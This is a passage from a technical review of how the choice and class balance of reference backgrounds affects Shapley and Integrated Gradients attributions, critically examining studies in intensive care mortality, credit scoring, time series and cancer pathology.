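The same reweighting can remove a class. In the three-class example, someone might leave out the target class because its reference shows no contrast with the case. The weights are then ½, ½ and 0, the base value falls from 1/3 to 0, and the attributions become 0.25 and 0.75. Both attributions are 1.5 times their balanced values because the target class had a third of the weight but added nothing to them.

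The closest example comes from particle physics. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from ten kinds of ordinary collision. They drew about 20 references from each of the ten kinds and computed Integrated Gradients for 5,000 heavy-quark events. They averaged the attributions with equal weights, then averaged the same attributions again with weights proportional to each kind's cross-section, a measure of how often that kind of collision occurs.

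With equal weights, the masses of the jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, ranked among the top five features even though they hardly distinguish the two kinds of event. They ranked much lower with the cross-section weights. Bardhan and colleagues then retrained the network on only the top-ranked features. For networks with fewer than about 15 features, the features chosen using either average were better than those chosen using a reference of all zeros, and the cross-section weights did slightly better than equal ones.

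This is weak evidence about which weights give better attributions, because retraining measures how useful a feature is to a new network, which may differ from how much the original network relied on it. The cross-section average may also be noisy. Two of the ten processes produce the largest share of ordinary collisions, and if they get most of the weight, the average depends mainly on about 40 references.

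The same loss of precision occurs whenever someone draws equal numbers of references from each class and then weights the classes unequally. With 50 positives and 50 negatives reweighted to 4.4% and 95.6%, the estimate is about as precise as one from 55 references in natural proportions, if attributions vary equally within both classes. An analyst who cares mainly about the natural mix should therefore draw more references from the common class.

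Reweighting also cannot change who is in a class, so a second hospital with much older patients in each class would need its own references.

### Where the two routes give different results

The proof holds only if every step between the references and the final number is linear. Taking absolute values before averaging is not linear. In the additive example, the average of the absolute attributions is 2 for each feature instead of 1, so the two averages no longer add up to f(x) minus the base value.

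The order of the features can also change. In Merrick and Taly's census example, weighting the five groups of references equally gives capital gain an attribution of −0.14 and education −0.12. Taking absolute values before averaging puts education ahead, at 0.15 against 0.14 for capital gain. Averaging ranks also puts education ahead, because capital gain leads in only one group and its rank there does not reflect the size of its attribution, −0.70. Such averages can be useful measures of how strongly a feature matters across comparisons, but they need a different name from the balanced attribution. Taking absolute values after averaging over the references, to summarise many explained cases, preserves the equivalence.

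Conditional value functions break it in another way, because they make the class shares depend on which features are kept. For the case (1, 1) with feature 1 kept, the references (1, 0) and (1, 1) match and (0, 0) does not. The pooled conditional attributions are 0.083 and 0.583. The rare class has no separate conditional attributions to average, because its only reference never matches the case.

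Separate and pooled runs of Kernel SHAP can disagree if an optional setting keeps only some of the features. Without that setting, the regression is linear in the values of v, so the runs agree if they use the same sets of features. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the documentation for one implementation, lists one option that returns a fixed number of features, such as ten, and others that choose the number by a statistical criterion.

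When the software selects features, averaging separate runs can credit a different feature than a pooled run does. Suppose that, in an additive model, feature 1 has an attribution of 0.30 against one class and −0.30 against another, feature 2 has 0.02 against both, and the software keeps only one feature. In both separate runs, it keeps feature 1 and assigns it the whole total, 0.32 in one and −0.28 in the other, so feature 1's average attribution is 0.02. In a pooled run, feature 1's attributions cancel out, so the software keeps feature 2 and assigns it the same total of 0.02. Turning off feature selection avoids the problem.

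### Averaging the inputs instead

The last exception is the most tempting, because it reduces the background set to a single reference. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, propose a background called Proto as part of drXAI, a method for discarding uninformative parts of time series. They first average all the training series in each class and then average the class averages:

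Proto = [ mean input of class 1 + … + mean input of class K ] / K.

Averaging the class sets this way gives every class the same influence on the reference, unlike a plain average over the dataset. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), a study of microscope images of tissue, argues that a plain average often favours the dominant class. However, giving classes equal influence on an average input differs from giving them equal weight in an average attribution.

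| Background in the three-class example | Base value | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced mix | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Balanced mix without the target class | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Proto, the point (2/3, 1/3) | 2/9 | 2/9 | 5/9 |

The two results differ because the balanced mix gets its base value by averaging the outputs 0, 0 and 1, whereas Proto multiplies the averaged features, 2/3 × 1/3. The two always agree for a linear model but usually not for others, though they can agree by coincidence. For example, averaging only the references (1, 0) and (0, 0) gives the point (0.5, 0), and the attributions against it are 0.25 and 0.75, the same as in the second row. They match because the two references differ in only one feature and the product is linear in each feature separately.

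The averaged input may also resemble no member of any class. If a whale can call at any moment in a recording, averaging thousands of recordings smooths the calls away.

Serramazza and colleagues compared Proto with a reference of all zeros. They trained a fast classifier and explained its predictions using feature ablation or sampled Shapley values. They then kept the parts of the series with the highest attributions and retrained three other classifiers on them. Two datasets were synthetic, so the informative parts were known. The last row of the table averages over the 14 combinations of dataset and classifier completed in all four settings.

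| Test | Result | Ablation, Proto | Ablation, zeros | Shapley, Proto | Shapley, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 40 channels | Informative channels found, out of 20 | 19 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| | Mean accuracy | 73.5% | 58.6% | 65.8% | 55.5% |
| Synthetic, 20,000 time points | Informative points found, out of 10,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| | Mean accuracy | 85.0% | 80.1% | 88.2% | 60.8% |
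| Four real datasets, many channels | Mean accuracy | 66.50% | 68.90% | 69.22% | 66.58% |
| Five real datasets, one channel | Mean accuracy | 76.60% | 76.45% | 75.26% | 74.51% |

No setting selected an uninformative part of the synthetic data, so Proto did better there by finding more of the informative parts. Its advantage was much weaker on the real data. With many channels, Proto improved the Shapley version by 2.6 percentage points and worsened the ablation version by 2.4, mainly because of one dataset of exercise recordings. With one channel, its leads were 0.15 and 0.75 points.

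Serramazza and colleagues describe Proto's single-channel lead as a "big margin" in their results but conclude that Proto "marginally outperforms" zeros. "Marginally" fits the completed runs better. One classifier ran out of memory on a dataset of city sounds after selection with either zero background. Counting those failures as zero accuracy would raise Proto's leads to about 3.5 points, but the failures reflect memory use more than attribution quality.

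The settings also kept different amounts of data, which makes accuracy hard to interpret. In five of the ten single-channel comparisons, Proto and zeros kept almost the same number of time points. Proto's accuracy was 6.8 points higher than that of zeros in one of these, on recordings of right whales, 1.1 points lower in another, and within one point in the other three. None of the comparisons tests how well Proto approximates a balanced background, because the only alternative was zeros.

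*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found mostly small differences between a zero and an average background. The few large differences favored the average. In preliminary experiments, a set of randomly sampled training series did marginally better than both but required much more computation.

That computing time is the best argument for Proto. On the city sounds, which have ten classes, the Shapley attributions took 150 minutes with one reference. Time grows in proportion to the number of references, so 20 from each class would take about three weeks. A faster compromise is to use each class average as a separate reference and average the ten resulting attributions, which would take about 25 hours. This avoids blending the classes and keeps a separate result for each, but it still averages inputs within each class, so it is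 not equivalent to a balanced background of real series.

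## What do experiments show about balancing the background?

Liu and colleagues, who argued that imbalance inflates the attributions of minority cases, also ran an early experiment on balanced backgrounds. They used data on 44,918 patients, 8.8% of whom died in hospital, from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict death from 21 measurements, including age, heart rate and blood urea nitrogen, and explained its scores with DeepSHAP. To isolate the effect of the background, they kept the network the same and compared a background with the natural 8.8% of deaths to one with 50%.

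### Fewer odd points in the plots

Liu and colleagues first compared the explanations by eye, using beeswarm plots. These plots have a row for each feature, with a dot for each explained case. The dot's position gives the attribution and its colour gives the feature's value. Old age generally raised the predicted risk of death, so a dot that showed age lowering an old patient's risk looked out of place. They marked 14 such dots in the plot for the natural mix. When they switched to the balanced background, only three of these still looked out of place.

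A tidier plot is easier to read but may not be more accurate. In an additive model, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's value, so every point would follow the trend whatever the background's class mix. Points off the trend must come from interactions between features or from errors in DeepSHAP's approximation. If a point comes from an interaction, it correctly describes how the network handles an unusual patient, and a background that hides it removes information.

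Liu and colleagues investigated one of the three points that remained, the patient with the fourth-highest chloride level. They replaced that level with the most similar patient's and left the other 20 measurements unchanged. The attribution of chloride turned negative, as it was for other patients with high chloride, and they concluded that the point was a genuine outlier. They report no such check for the 11 points that disappeared, so those could have been either errors or genuine outliers.

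The attribution method also affected the number of odd points. With Gradient SHAP, a method related to Integrated Gradients that averages over many references, the same network and data produced five odd points instead of 14. Balancing the background removed three of the five.

### A small gain from retraining

For a numerical test, Liu and colleagues ranked the features by their average absolute attribution and trained new networks on only the top few. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows results for some of these shortlists of features. For the last column, they also balanced the explained cases.

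| Features kept | 8.8% deaths in background | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50%, balanced explained cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.747 | 0.747 |
| 4 | 0.756 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| 5 | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.778 | 0.775 |
| 7 | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| 9 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
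| 12 | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.821 |

The balanced background raised the AUC by 0.014 with three or four features and by at most 0.007 with more. With nine features the gain was zero, probably because every ranking had the same top nine features in a different order. Blood urea nitrogen and age ranked high under both backgrounds, so the improvement at three features may come from swapping a single feature.

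The gain also did not grow steadily as the background became more balanced. With five features, the backgrounds with 20% to 40% deaths did slightly worse than the natural mix. This could happen without any noise, because a shortlist changes abruptly when one feature overtakes another in the ranking. But Liu and colleagues report no repeated draws of either background, and a new draw alone can change a shortlist.

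Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens, using the same hospital data and family of methods. They compared rankings from 100 random backgrounds, all with the natural mix, and scored their overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. With 100 references in each background, the top quarter of the ranking, about five features, had an average index of 0.90. If two lists never differed by more than one feature, about three in ten pairs would differ. With 1,000 references, about one in five would. The second quarter was less stable, with an index of 0.79 for 100 references and 0.86 for 1,000. Some of the gain that Liu and colleagues found could therefore be due to which references happened to be drawn.

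Even a gain that held across many draws would not show that the balanced attributions describe the original network better, because retraining measures how useful the selected features are to a new network. If the original network relied heavily on a faulty measurement, a faithful explanation would rank that measurement first, but a new network trained on it would predict badly. Redundant features cause a similar problem. Haemoglobin and haematocrit both measure red blood cells, so the original network may use both, while a new network needs only one.

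Liu and colleagues had already corrected for the imbalance during training. They gave each death a weight of 0.92 and each survivor a weight of 0.08, so that deaths, at 8.8% of the patients, made up about 53% of the total weight. In a perfectly fitted network, these weights multiply the odds of death by 11.5, so a patient with a true risk of 8% gets a score of 50%. The base value for the natural mix is then far above the hospital's actual death rate. The balanced background also had nearly the same class mix as the weighted training data. The results may differ for a network trained without weights, but Liu and colleagues tested only one dataset and one network, so we can't tell.

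### Balancing the explained cases is a separate step

Liu and colleagues recommend balancing the explained cases as well as the background. They kept every patient who died and sampled equal numbers of survivors from three clusters of similar patients. This cut the explained cases from 8,982 to 1,579 and the computing time from 17.07 minutes to 3.72. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of explained cases, so any sample of 1,579 patients would have saved as much time, while balancing a background of fixed size saves none.

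They report that this step also corrected two of the three remaining odd points. With a fixed background, the step cannot have changed the attributions of the two patients those points represent. The most likely explanation is that the sampling, which left out about nine in ten survivors, left out these two patients.

Removing survivors can change the ranking of features, however, even though every attribution stays the same. If q is the share of deaths among the explained cases, a feature's importance is

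q × its average absolute attribution among deaths + (1 − q) × its average absolute attribution among survivors.

Suppose one feature has an average importance of 0.20 among patients who died and 0.02 among survivors, while another averages 0.05 in both groups. At the hospital's death rate of 8.8%, the first feature's overall importance is 0.036, so it ranks below the second. With 50% deaths, its importance is 0.11 and it ranks above the second, but this ranking doesn't describe the hospital's actual patients.

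The retraining results suggest that balancing the background produced most of the gain. With three or four features, the AUC was the same whether or not Liu and colleagues also balanced the explained cases. They did not test balanced explained cases with a natural background, which would have shown the effect of balancing the explained cases alone.

The data split leaves some doubt about the test. The plan was to explain patients from the validation set, a tenth of the total, and to score the new networks on the test set, a fifth of the total. But the 8,982 explained patients also make up a fifth, so they may have come from the test set. If so, the same patients were used both to choose the features and to score the networks.

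### How much redraws disagree

A bedside monitoring system shows how redraws matter in practice. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes software that uses 86 features to estimate the risk of deterioration in cardiac intensive care every five minutes. When the risk exceeds a threshold, the software computes Shapley attributions for the part of the model built from decision trees. It then sends the top five features to a language model, which writes a short note for the doctor.

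The background is a random sample of 100 five-minute windows. Only 4.4% of windows precede a deterioration, so the sample contains four or five such windows on average. Boulanger considers this background defensible at the bedside because it compares the patient with a typical one. To check how stable the attributions are, he drew ten backgrounds at each of five sizes. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of an attribution across draws relative to its average size.

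| References | Top-five overlap (Jaccard index) | Rank correlation | Relative variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.776 | 0.857 | 0.333 |
| 50 | 0.825 | 0.900 | 0.293 |
| 100 | 0.869 | 0.938 | 0.229 |
| 200 | 0.882 | 0.931 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.870 | 0.931 | 0.340 |

Replacing one of the top five features lowers the index to 0.667. An average of 0.869 therefore means that the top five change in about four out of ten comparisons between draws, if no more than one feature changes at a time. Boulanger overstates the problem by reading 0.869 as roughly one feature changing from one draw to the next. The doctor's note names only two features, and Boulanger did not measure how stable those two are.

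Features about record-keeping, such as the time since the last nursing note, had the most stable attributions, with a relative variation of 0.049 at 100 references, although he had expected them to have the least stable. One of these features ranked first in 42% of windows, so a doctor may learn little about the patient's body from a stable explanation.

Boulanger also takes the flattening of the overlap as support for using 100 references. This is hard to accept as general advice, because the relative variation rises between 100 and 500 references, when sampling noise should fall. He notes that ten draws are too few to interpret this rise. In the larger experiment by Yuan and colleagues, attributions kept getting steadier up to 1,000 references.

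Hwang and colleagues also found that increasing the number of references well beyond 100 improved stability. For the transformer network on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top three features differed between two runs in 49% of comparisons with 100 random references and in 19% with 1,600. A nearly balanced background can evidently be unstable too. Their dataset on American incomes has 44% positives without any adjustment, but its top three features differed in 24% of comparisons with 100 references.

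Spreading the references evenly across the range of predictions did not solve the problem either. On the credit data, the top three features differed in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and on which of three sampling methods was used, including this one. The attributions changed little between draws, but the rankings changed because several features had attributions of similar size. This also happened for borrowers whose scores were close to 0 or 1. Showing the sizes along with the ranks would make readers less likely to mistake a near tie for a clear order.

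None of these three studies redrew a balanced background. The earlier formula for the uncertainty of a weighted average gives some idea of what to expect. It assumes a fixed number of references from each class. If the analyst draws n references at random instead, the variance has an extra term,

π (1 − π)(a_1 − a_0)² / n,

where π is the share of the minority class, and a_1 and a_0 are the feature's attributions against the minority and majority classes.

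Suppose a background has 100 references, the minority share is 4.4%, attributions against single references have a standard deviation of 0.3 in both classes, and the two class attributions differ by 0.5. The typical error is 0.032 with random references and 0.030 with either fixed natural proportions or a balanced background. Nearly all of the noise comes from differences among references of the same class, which balancing does not reduce. If the standard deviation in the minority class is 0.5, the balanced background has the largest error, 0.041, against 0.033 for random references. An analyst who wants steadier explanations should therefore use more references before considering a different class mix.

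### When the training data changes too

Other studies balance the model's training data. Ihalapathirana, Chandra and colleagues (*Influence of Data Characteristics on Machine Learning Classification Performance and Stability*, 2024) predicted which patients with type 2 diabetes in eastern Finland would have poor long-term blood sugar control. They compared linear discriminant analysis (a simple linear classifier), XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) and a neural network, each with five features. They trained each model on between 10% and 100% of the available data, with and without balancing, and used the training data as the background.

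They conclude that larger and balanced datasets give more stable attributions and that the top feature is more reliable than the rest. But each balanced dataset changed the model as well as the background, and balancing also made the background larger. Ihalapathirana and colleagues used SMOTE, which creates artificial minority cases by blending real ones. The full training data had 5,401 patients with adequate control and 447 without, so a balanced set needs about 4,950 artificial patients, who make up about nine in ten of the minority references in that background.

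With all the training data, balancing raised the linear model's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy over the two classes) from 0.733 to 0.858, but its AUC barely changed, from 0.913 to 0.914. This suggests that the model ranked patients about as well as before but gave more of them scores above the cut-off. Average absolute attributions were also larger with balancing, but a general rise in scores could produce this without any change in the background.

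The evidence on stability has a further problem. Ihalapathirana and colleagues measured variation across ten rounds of cross-validation, each of which trains a new model and explains different patients. They claim that larger datasets give steadier values, and as an example they list the variances for one feature of the linear model, from 100% of the data down to 10%: 0.0028, 0.0003, 0.0004, 0.0002 and 0.0001. In that order, the full data has the highest variance and the smallest sample the lowest, which contradicts their claim, though they may have printed the list backwards.

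Rai and colleagues varied the model in their lung cancer study by training XGBoost, a random forest and a neural network on eight sets of patients with different shares of cancer. For 100 patients, they compared each model's top ten features with those of the same type of model trained on balanced data. Agreement fell as cancer became rarer in the training data. When the training set had 82 cancers, fewer than 10% of the features held the same rank in both lists. For one patient with cancer, the XGBoost attribution for smoking fell from 0.16 to 0.05.

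Rai and colleagues also plotted the average predicted risk at different ages and smoking levels. The plots indicate that the models had learned different things, so faithful explanations of them should differ too. The predicted risk from the balanced XGBoost model rose steadily with age, while the risk from the model trained on 82 cancers rose and fell erratically. The neural network trained on 82 cancers predicted the highest risk for former heavy smokers rather than current smokers.

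The number of cancers fell along with their share, so the models also had far less information about the disease, which could have made them worse even if the classes had been balanced. A second balanced model, trained on another sample of patients without cancer, would have shown how much retraining alone changes the top ten. Without that control the significance tests mean little, because the balanced model matches itself perfectly and almost any retrained model would differ significantly from it.

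Retraining a model can change its explanations more than changing the background does. Hwang and colleagues varied the random seed for training and the background separately. Changing the seed generally altered explanations more on their two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, while changing the background altered them more on the two large datasets.

Writing φ(model, background) for a feature's attribution, the difference between a fully balanced procedure and a fully natural one is

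φ(balanced, balanced) − φ(natural, natural) = [ φ(balanced, balanced) − φ(balanced, natural) ] + [ φ(balanced, natural) − φ(natural, natural) ].

The first bracket measures the effect of changing the background with the model fixed, and the second measures the effect of changing the model with the background fixed. An experiment that changes both measures only the sum of the two effects, which may reinforce each other or cancel out. Explaining the balanced model again, against the natural background, would separate the two effects without further training.

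### What a clean test would hold fixed

The table compares the studies on the points that matter for isolating the background.

| Study | Model | Class mix of the background | Repeated draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Fixed | From 8.8% to 50% deaths | None reported |
| Yuan and colleagues | Fixed | Natural | 100 at each size |
| Boulanger | Fixed | Natural | 10 at each size |
| Hwang and colleagues | Fixed for redraws | Natural or close to it | 5 |
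| Ihalapathirana and colleagues | Retrained | Changes with the training data | 10, each with a new model |
| Rai and colleagues | Retrained | Not specified | None reported |

Only Liu and colleagues changed the class mix while keeping the model fixed, but they did not use repeated draws. A clean test would combine their comparison with the repeated draws used by Yuan and colleagues. It would use one trained model, the same explained cases in their natural proportions, the same output and scale, the same attribution method, and only real cases as references.

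The tester can also keep the references fixed by forming both mixes from the same per-class attributions and changing only the weights. Any difference between the two mixes then comes from the weights. Repeating the draw 100 times would show whether this difference is larger than the difference between two draws of the same mix. If the test includes retraining on the top features, each shortlist needs several training runs, because their results also vary by chance.

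Choosing which outcome to measure is harder. Exact Shapley values are faithful to the model under either background mix, so measuring faithfulness cannot show which mix is better. The tester has to first state a question, such as what sets this patient apart from the hospital's average patient, and then test which explanation helps doctors answer it correctly.

Repeating the analysis with many background draws would take little computing. Liu and colleagues needed 17 minutes on a four-core computer to explain the predictions for 8,982 patients against one background. At that rate, 100 backgrounds of the same size would take about 28 hours.

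## Which classes should supply the references?

Merrick and Taly advise people to name the references in the question they are asking. The table does this for a picture that a model classifies as a cat. The output is the "cat" score in every row, and only the references change.

| References | Question they suit | The attributions add up to the picture's score minus |
|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | What sets this picture apart from a mix of everything? | the equal average of the class means |
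| Every class but cats | What sets it apart from everything that isn't a cat? | the equal average of the other class means |
| Dogs only | Why a cat and not a dog? | the dogs' mean score |
| Cats only | What is unusual about this cat? | the cats' mean score |
| Similar pictures with another predicted class | What would tip the decision? | those pictures' mean score |
| Pictures with a neutral score | Why is the score above or below average? | the average score in the data |

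### Keeping or dropping the predicted class

The first two options are closely related. A typical member of a class scores close to the class average, so its attributions against that class sum to nearly zero. If each of these attributions is also small, dropping that class from the K classes multiplies the balanced attributions by about K/(K − 1), which is the factor of 1.5 in the three-class example. The balanced attributions double with two classes but grow by only 11% with ten, and the order of the features hardly changes. For an unusual member, some attributions against its own class can be large, so dropping that class may change the order.

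Excluding the predicted class from the references causes problems when the model is undecided. Suppose two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the true chance of class 1 is 0.1 + 0.4 x1 + 0.4 x2. Suppose also that the model has learned this function exactly. Each feature then equals 1 in 70% of class 1 cases and 30% of class 0 cases. The model gives the case (1, 0) a score of 0.5.

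| References | Base value | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0.34 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| Class 1 | 0.66 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| Balanced mix | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

If retraining nudged this score from 0.49 to 0.51, the predicted class would change from 0 to 1, and the references would switch from class 1 to class 0. Feature 1 would replace feature 2 at the top of the list, even though the model had barely changed. The balanced mix avoids this jump because it gives every case the same references, which also lets an analyst compare attributions between cases with different predictions.

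Using a named alternative class also avoids the jump, provided the person asking chooses it. For "why a cat and not a dog?", it is usually better to explain the difference between the two scores than the cat score alone. A feature may separate the two animals mainly by lowering the dog score, and an explanation of the cat score could miss it.

### Payers or defaulters?

With two outcomes, dropping the predicted class leaves only one class, and an example from credit scoring shows how much the explanation depends on which class that is. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Explain Without Context*, trained an ensemble of decision trees on the Give Me Some Credit data to predict default. They explained the score of one applicant who had defaulted despite a predicted risk near the median, using three backgrounds: all applicants, only those who defaulted, and only those who paid.

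Monthly income was the most important feature when the applicant was compared with all applicants or with payers, and it raised the applicant's risk. In the comparison with defaulters, income mattered less than the number of payments over 90 days late and the share of available credit in use. Credit use raised the risk in the first two comparisons and lowered it in the third, presumably because the applicant used more credit than most payers but less than most defaulters.

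The explanation based on all applicants resembled the one based on payers because payers make up about 93% of the data. Woźnica and colleagues prefer the defaulters as the reference here. The bank already knows that the applicant defaulted and wants to know why the model did not give a higher score. The best use of a case's own class as the reference is to find out why the model missed a case it should have recognised. The same comparison would not help a refused applicant much.

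In a second example, Woźnica and colleagues take the customer's side and prefer payers. The model is a simple sum, 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings, and a higher score is better. They report that wages raised one customer's score against the whole population but lowered it more than savings did against payers. The printed numbers cannot produce this result, because the customer's wages of 35 are below the average of both groups (40 for defaulters and 60 for payers). The result does follow if the labels "wages" and "savings" are swapped in the data:

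| References | Wages | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 25.0 | −3.3 |
| Payers | −58.3 | −16.7 |
| 20% payers, 80% defaulters | 8.3 | −6.0 |

Wages then raise the score as long as payers make up less than 30% of the background. A customer who saw only the last row might conclude that wages were not a problem.

The comparison with payers is more useful to this customer, but they can't tell from it how much more they need to earn. The −58.3 is the distance from an average payer, who may be far above the lender's cut-off.

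The right comparison can also depend on more than the outcome. Woźnica and colleagues explained a model's valuation of the goalkeeper Yuriy Lodygin, whose reflexes are rated 82. Reflexes contributed the most to his value when the references were all footballers, and less when they were all goalkeepers. Compared with the most valuable goalkeepers, his reflexes lowered his value. Someone advising him on what to improve would want the last comparison, which requires choosing references by position as well as by value.

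### Similar cases with a different outcome

Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, take this idea further by choosing new references for every case. They point out that accepted applicants as a group may be very different from the person who was refused. For example, a customer with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with homeowners who have been with the bank for decades.

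They consider four backgrounds:

- the whole training set
- the training cases with a different label from the explained case
- the training cases with a different predicted class
- a set of counterfactuals, meaning cases close to the explained one that get a different prediction

The last set contains the 100 nearest training cases with a different prediction, where distance depends on how far apart two cases rank on each feature. The resulting method, CF-SHAP, also gives each feature a direction of change, towards the average of the 100 neighbours, because an applicant cannot tell from a Shapley value alone whether to raise or lower a feature.

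To test the method, Albini and colleagues simulated how people who had been refused might act on an explanation. Each simulated person changed only the few features that had contributed most to the refusal, moving them in the suggested directions and dividing the effort among them at random, until the model's decision changed. They measured the size of each person's change as the total change in percentile rank across those features. The score is the percentage of people for whom CF-SHAP led to a smaller change, minus the percentage for whom it led to a larger one.

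The table gives the scores against the differently predicted background, which Albini and colleagues call the hardest to beat. The experiments used up to 4,000 refused cases from each of three datasets, two on credit and one on wine ratings.

| Dataset | 1 feature changed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | −1.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Lending Club | −7.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
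| Wine quality | 7.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 9.7 |

The neighbours did better in 13 of the 15 comparisons. According to the main text, CF-SHAP beats the other backgrounds on all three datasets, but these appendix figures contradict that for people in the two credit datasets who change a single feature. The number of neighbours also matters. With only one neighbour, the score for home equity credit fell to between −6.4 and −31.7.

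It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the background. CF-SHAP used directions fitted to each case, while the other methods used one direction per feature for everybody, based on the feature's correlation with the label. The wine data suggest that the directions mattered a great deal. With more neighbours, the references become more like the full set of differently predicted cases, so the attributions should converge and the score should approach zero. With 1,000 neighbours, the score was still −37.0 when people changed five features. Giving both methods directions towards the average of their own references would separate the effect of the background from that of the directions.

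The simulation also scores an explanation higher if it leads to a different decision with smaller changes to the applicant's features, which is a good measure for someone who plans to act on the explanation. A shared background is better for an auditor who wants to know how the model treats applicants in general, because each applicant here has a separate background and base value, so the same attribution for income can mean different things for two people.

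### Tissue from the opposite class

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* applies the opposite-class idea to cancer diagnosis. A microscope slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small patches and a classifier combines them into one prediction. For a slide with a tumour, the references are patches from 30 tumour-free slides. The paper rejects the alternatives because zeros may have an unintended meaning for the network, an average over the dataset is often skewed towards the dominant class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide.

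The paper also changes the attribution method. Ordinary Integrated Gradients follows one class score between the reference r and the case x. The contrastive version follows the squared distance between the two inputs' logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. The attributions therefore add up to

‖ logits of x − logits of r ‖².

This total can never be negative, and it measures how much the scores differ without showing which class gained.

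To compare methods, the researchers started with patches from the opposite class and replaced them with the slide's own patches, beginning with those with the highest attributions. A method scores closer to 1 the sooner the classifier reaches the correct answer. The table shows this score for four of the six slide types and for both classifiers, an established one called CLAM and a simpler network.

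| Slides | Classifier | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Contrastive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer spread to lymph nodes | CLAM | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.950 |
| | Simple network | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.965 |
| Clear-cell kidney cancer | CLAM | 0.730 | 0.729 | 0.776 |
| | Simple network | 0.535 | 0.536 | 0.547 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | CLAM | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.312 |
| | Simple network | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.281 |
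| Lung squamous cell cancer | CLAM | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.603 |
| | Simple network | 0.676 | 0.672 | 0.759 |

The contrastive version beat the other two everywhere, though a further method, Integrated Decision Gradients, scored 0.302 on lung adenocarcinoma with the simple network.

None of these results shows that opposite-class references helped. Every method that needs references used the same ones, so the differences between those methods come from the formula. The main experiments don't test the same formula with zeros, the dataset average or random patches in place of the opposite-class patches. The closest comparison is with the plain gradient, which uses no references and scored within 0.01 of Integrated Gradients on every slide type. That comparison also changes the method, but it gives no sign that the opposite-class patches improved the ranking.

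The scoring procedure would complicate even a proper ablation. It starts from opposite-class patches, so it may favour attributions that use such patches as references. A fair test would repeat the scoring with several starting points.

### Cases with a neutral score

All the options so far except the neighbours choose references by class. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, proposes choosing them by score instead. If the question is why a score differs from the average, the references should be real cases that the model scores as average. He calls these references a prediction-neutral background.

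The whole dataset has the same base value by definition, but that value averages very high and very low scores. Each neutral reference should have a score close to the average. For a doctor whose patients have an average risk of 9%, the references would be patients with a risk of about 9%.

If the model's probabilities are accurate, the neutral background has roughly the natural mix of classes, not a balanced one. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 9%, 9% will die, which is also the death rate among all patients. The background leaves out the clear-cut cases of both classes.

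The attributions can still differ from those for the whole dataset. Hentschel shows this with the model (x1 − 1)² + x2, whose average output is 2. Across many cases, the average attributions against the whole population would be zero for both features. Against about 100 neutral cases they were 0.62 and −0.56, because a case near the centre of the data needs a higher than usual x2 to reach an output of 2. So x2 appears to lower the typical score, even though a typical case has an ordinary x2. Readers would need to know what the neutral cases are like to make sense of this.

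With several classes, a case has to be neutral for every output at once. Hentschel uses centred logits, which are the logits minus their average for that input, and looks for cases close to the average vector. He tried this on 1,797 small images of handwritten digits, with a network that classified 98% of the test images correctly. He started with the 100 training images closest to the neutral point, then adjusted the selection to bring its average closer to that point.

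| Background | Distance of its average output from neutral |
|---|---|
| Black image | 2.13 |
| Average training image | 0.83 |
| 100 simulated images | 0.28 |
| 100 random training images | 0.27 |
| 100 selected neutral images | 0.16 |

The selected images were the closest to neutral on average, but the argument for the method is that each reference is neutral individually, which the table does not measure. An image at the neutral point would hardly favour any digit, and a network this accurate probably scores few images that way. Some of the 100 selected images could be confidently classified digits whose scores cancel out. If the neutral point is the average over the 1,257 training images, using all of them as the background would give a distance of zero.

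Hentschel also drew 1,000 random backgrounds of 100 images each. The attributions typically differed between draws by about 10% of their size, and two draws shared 92% of their top ten pixels on average. The attributions did not vary with the black image or with the neutral background, which is always the same for a given dataset and model. He acknowledges that new training data or a retrained model would still change the result. The experiment shows that the method is repeatable, but it does not test whether the method helps people understand the digits better.

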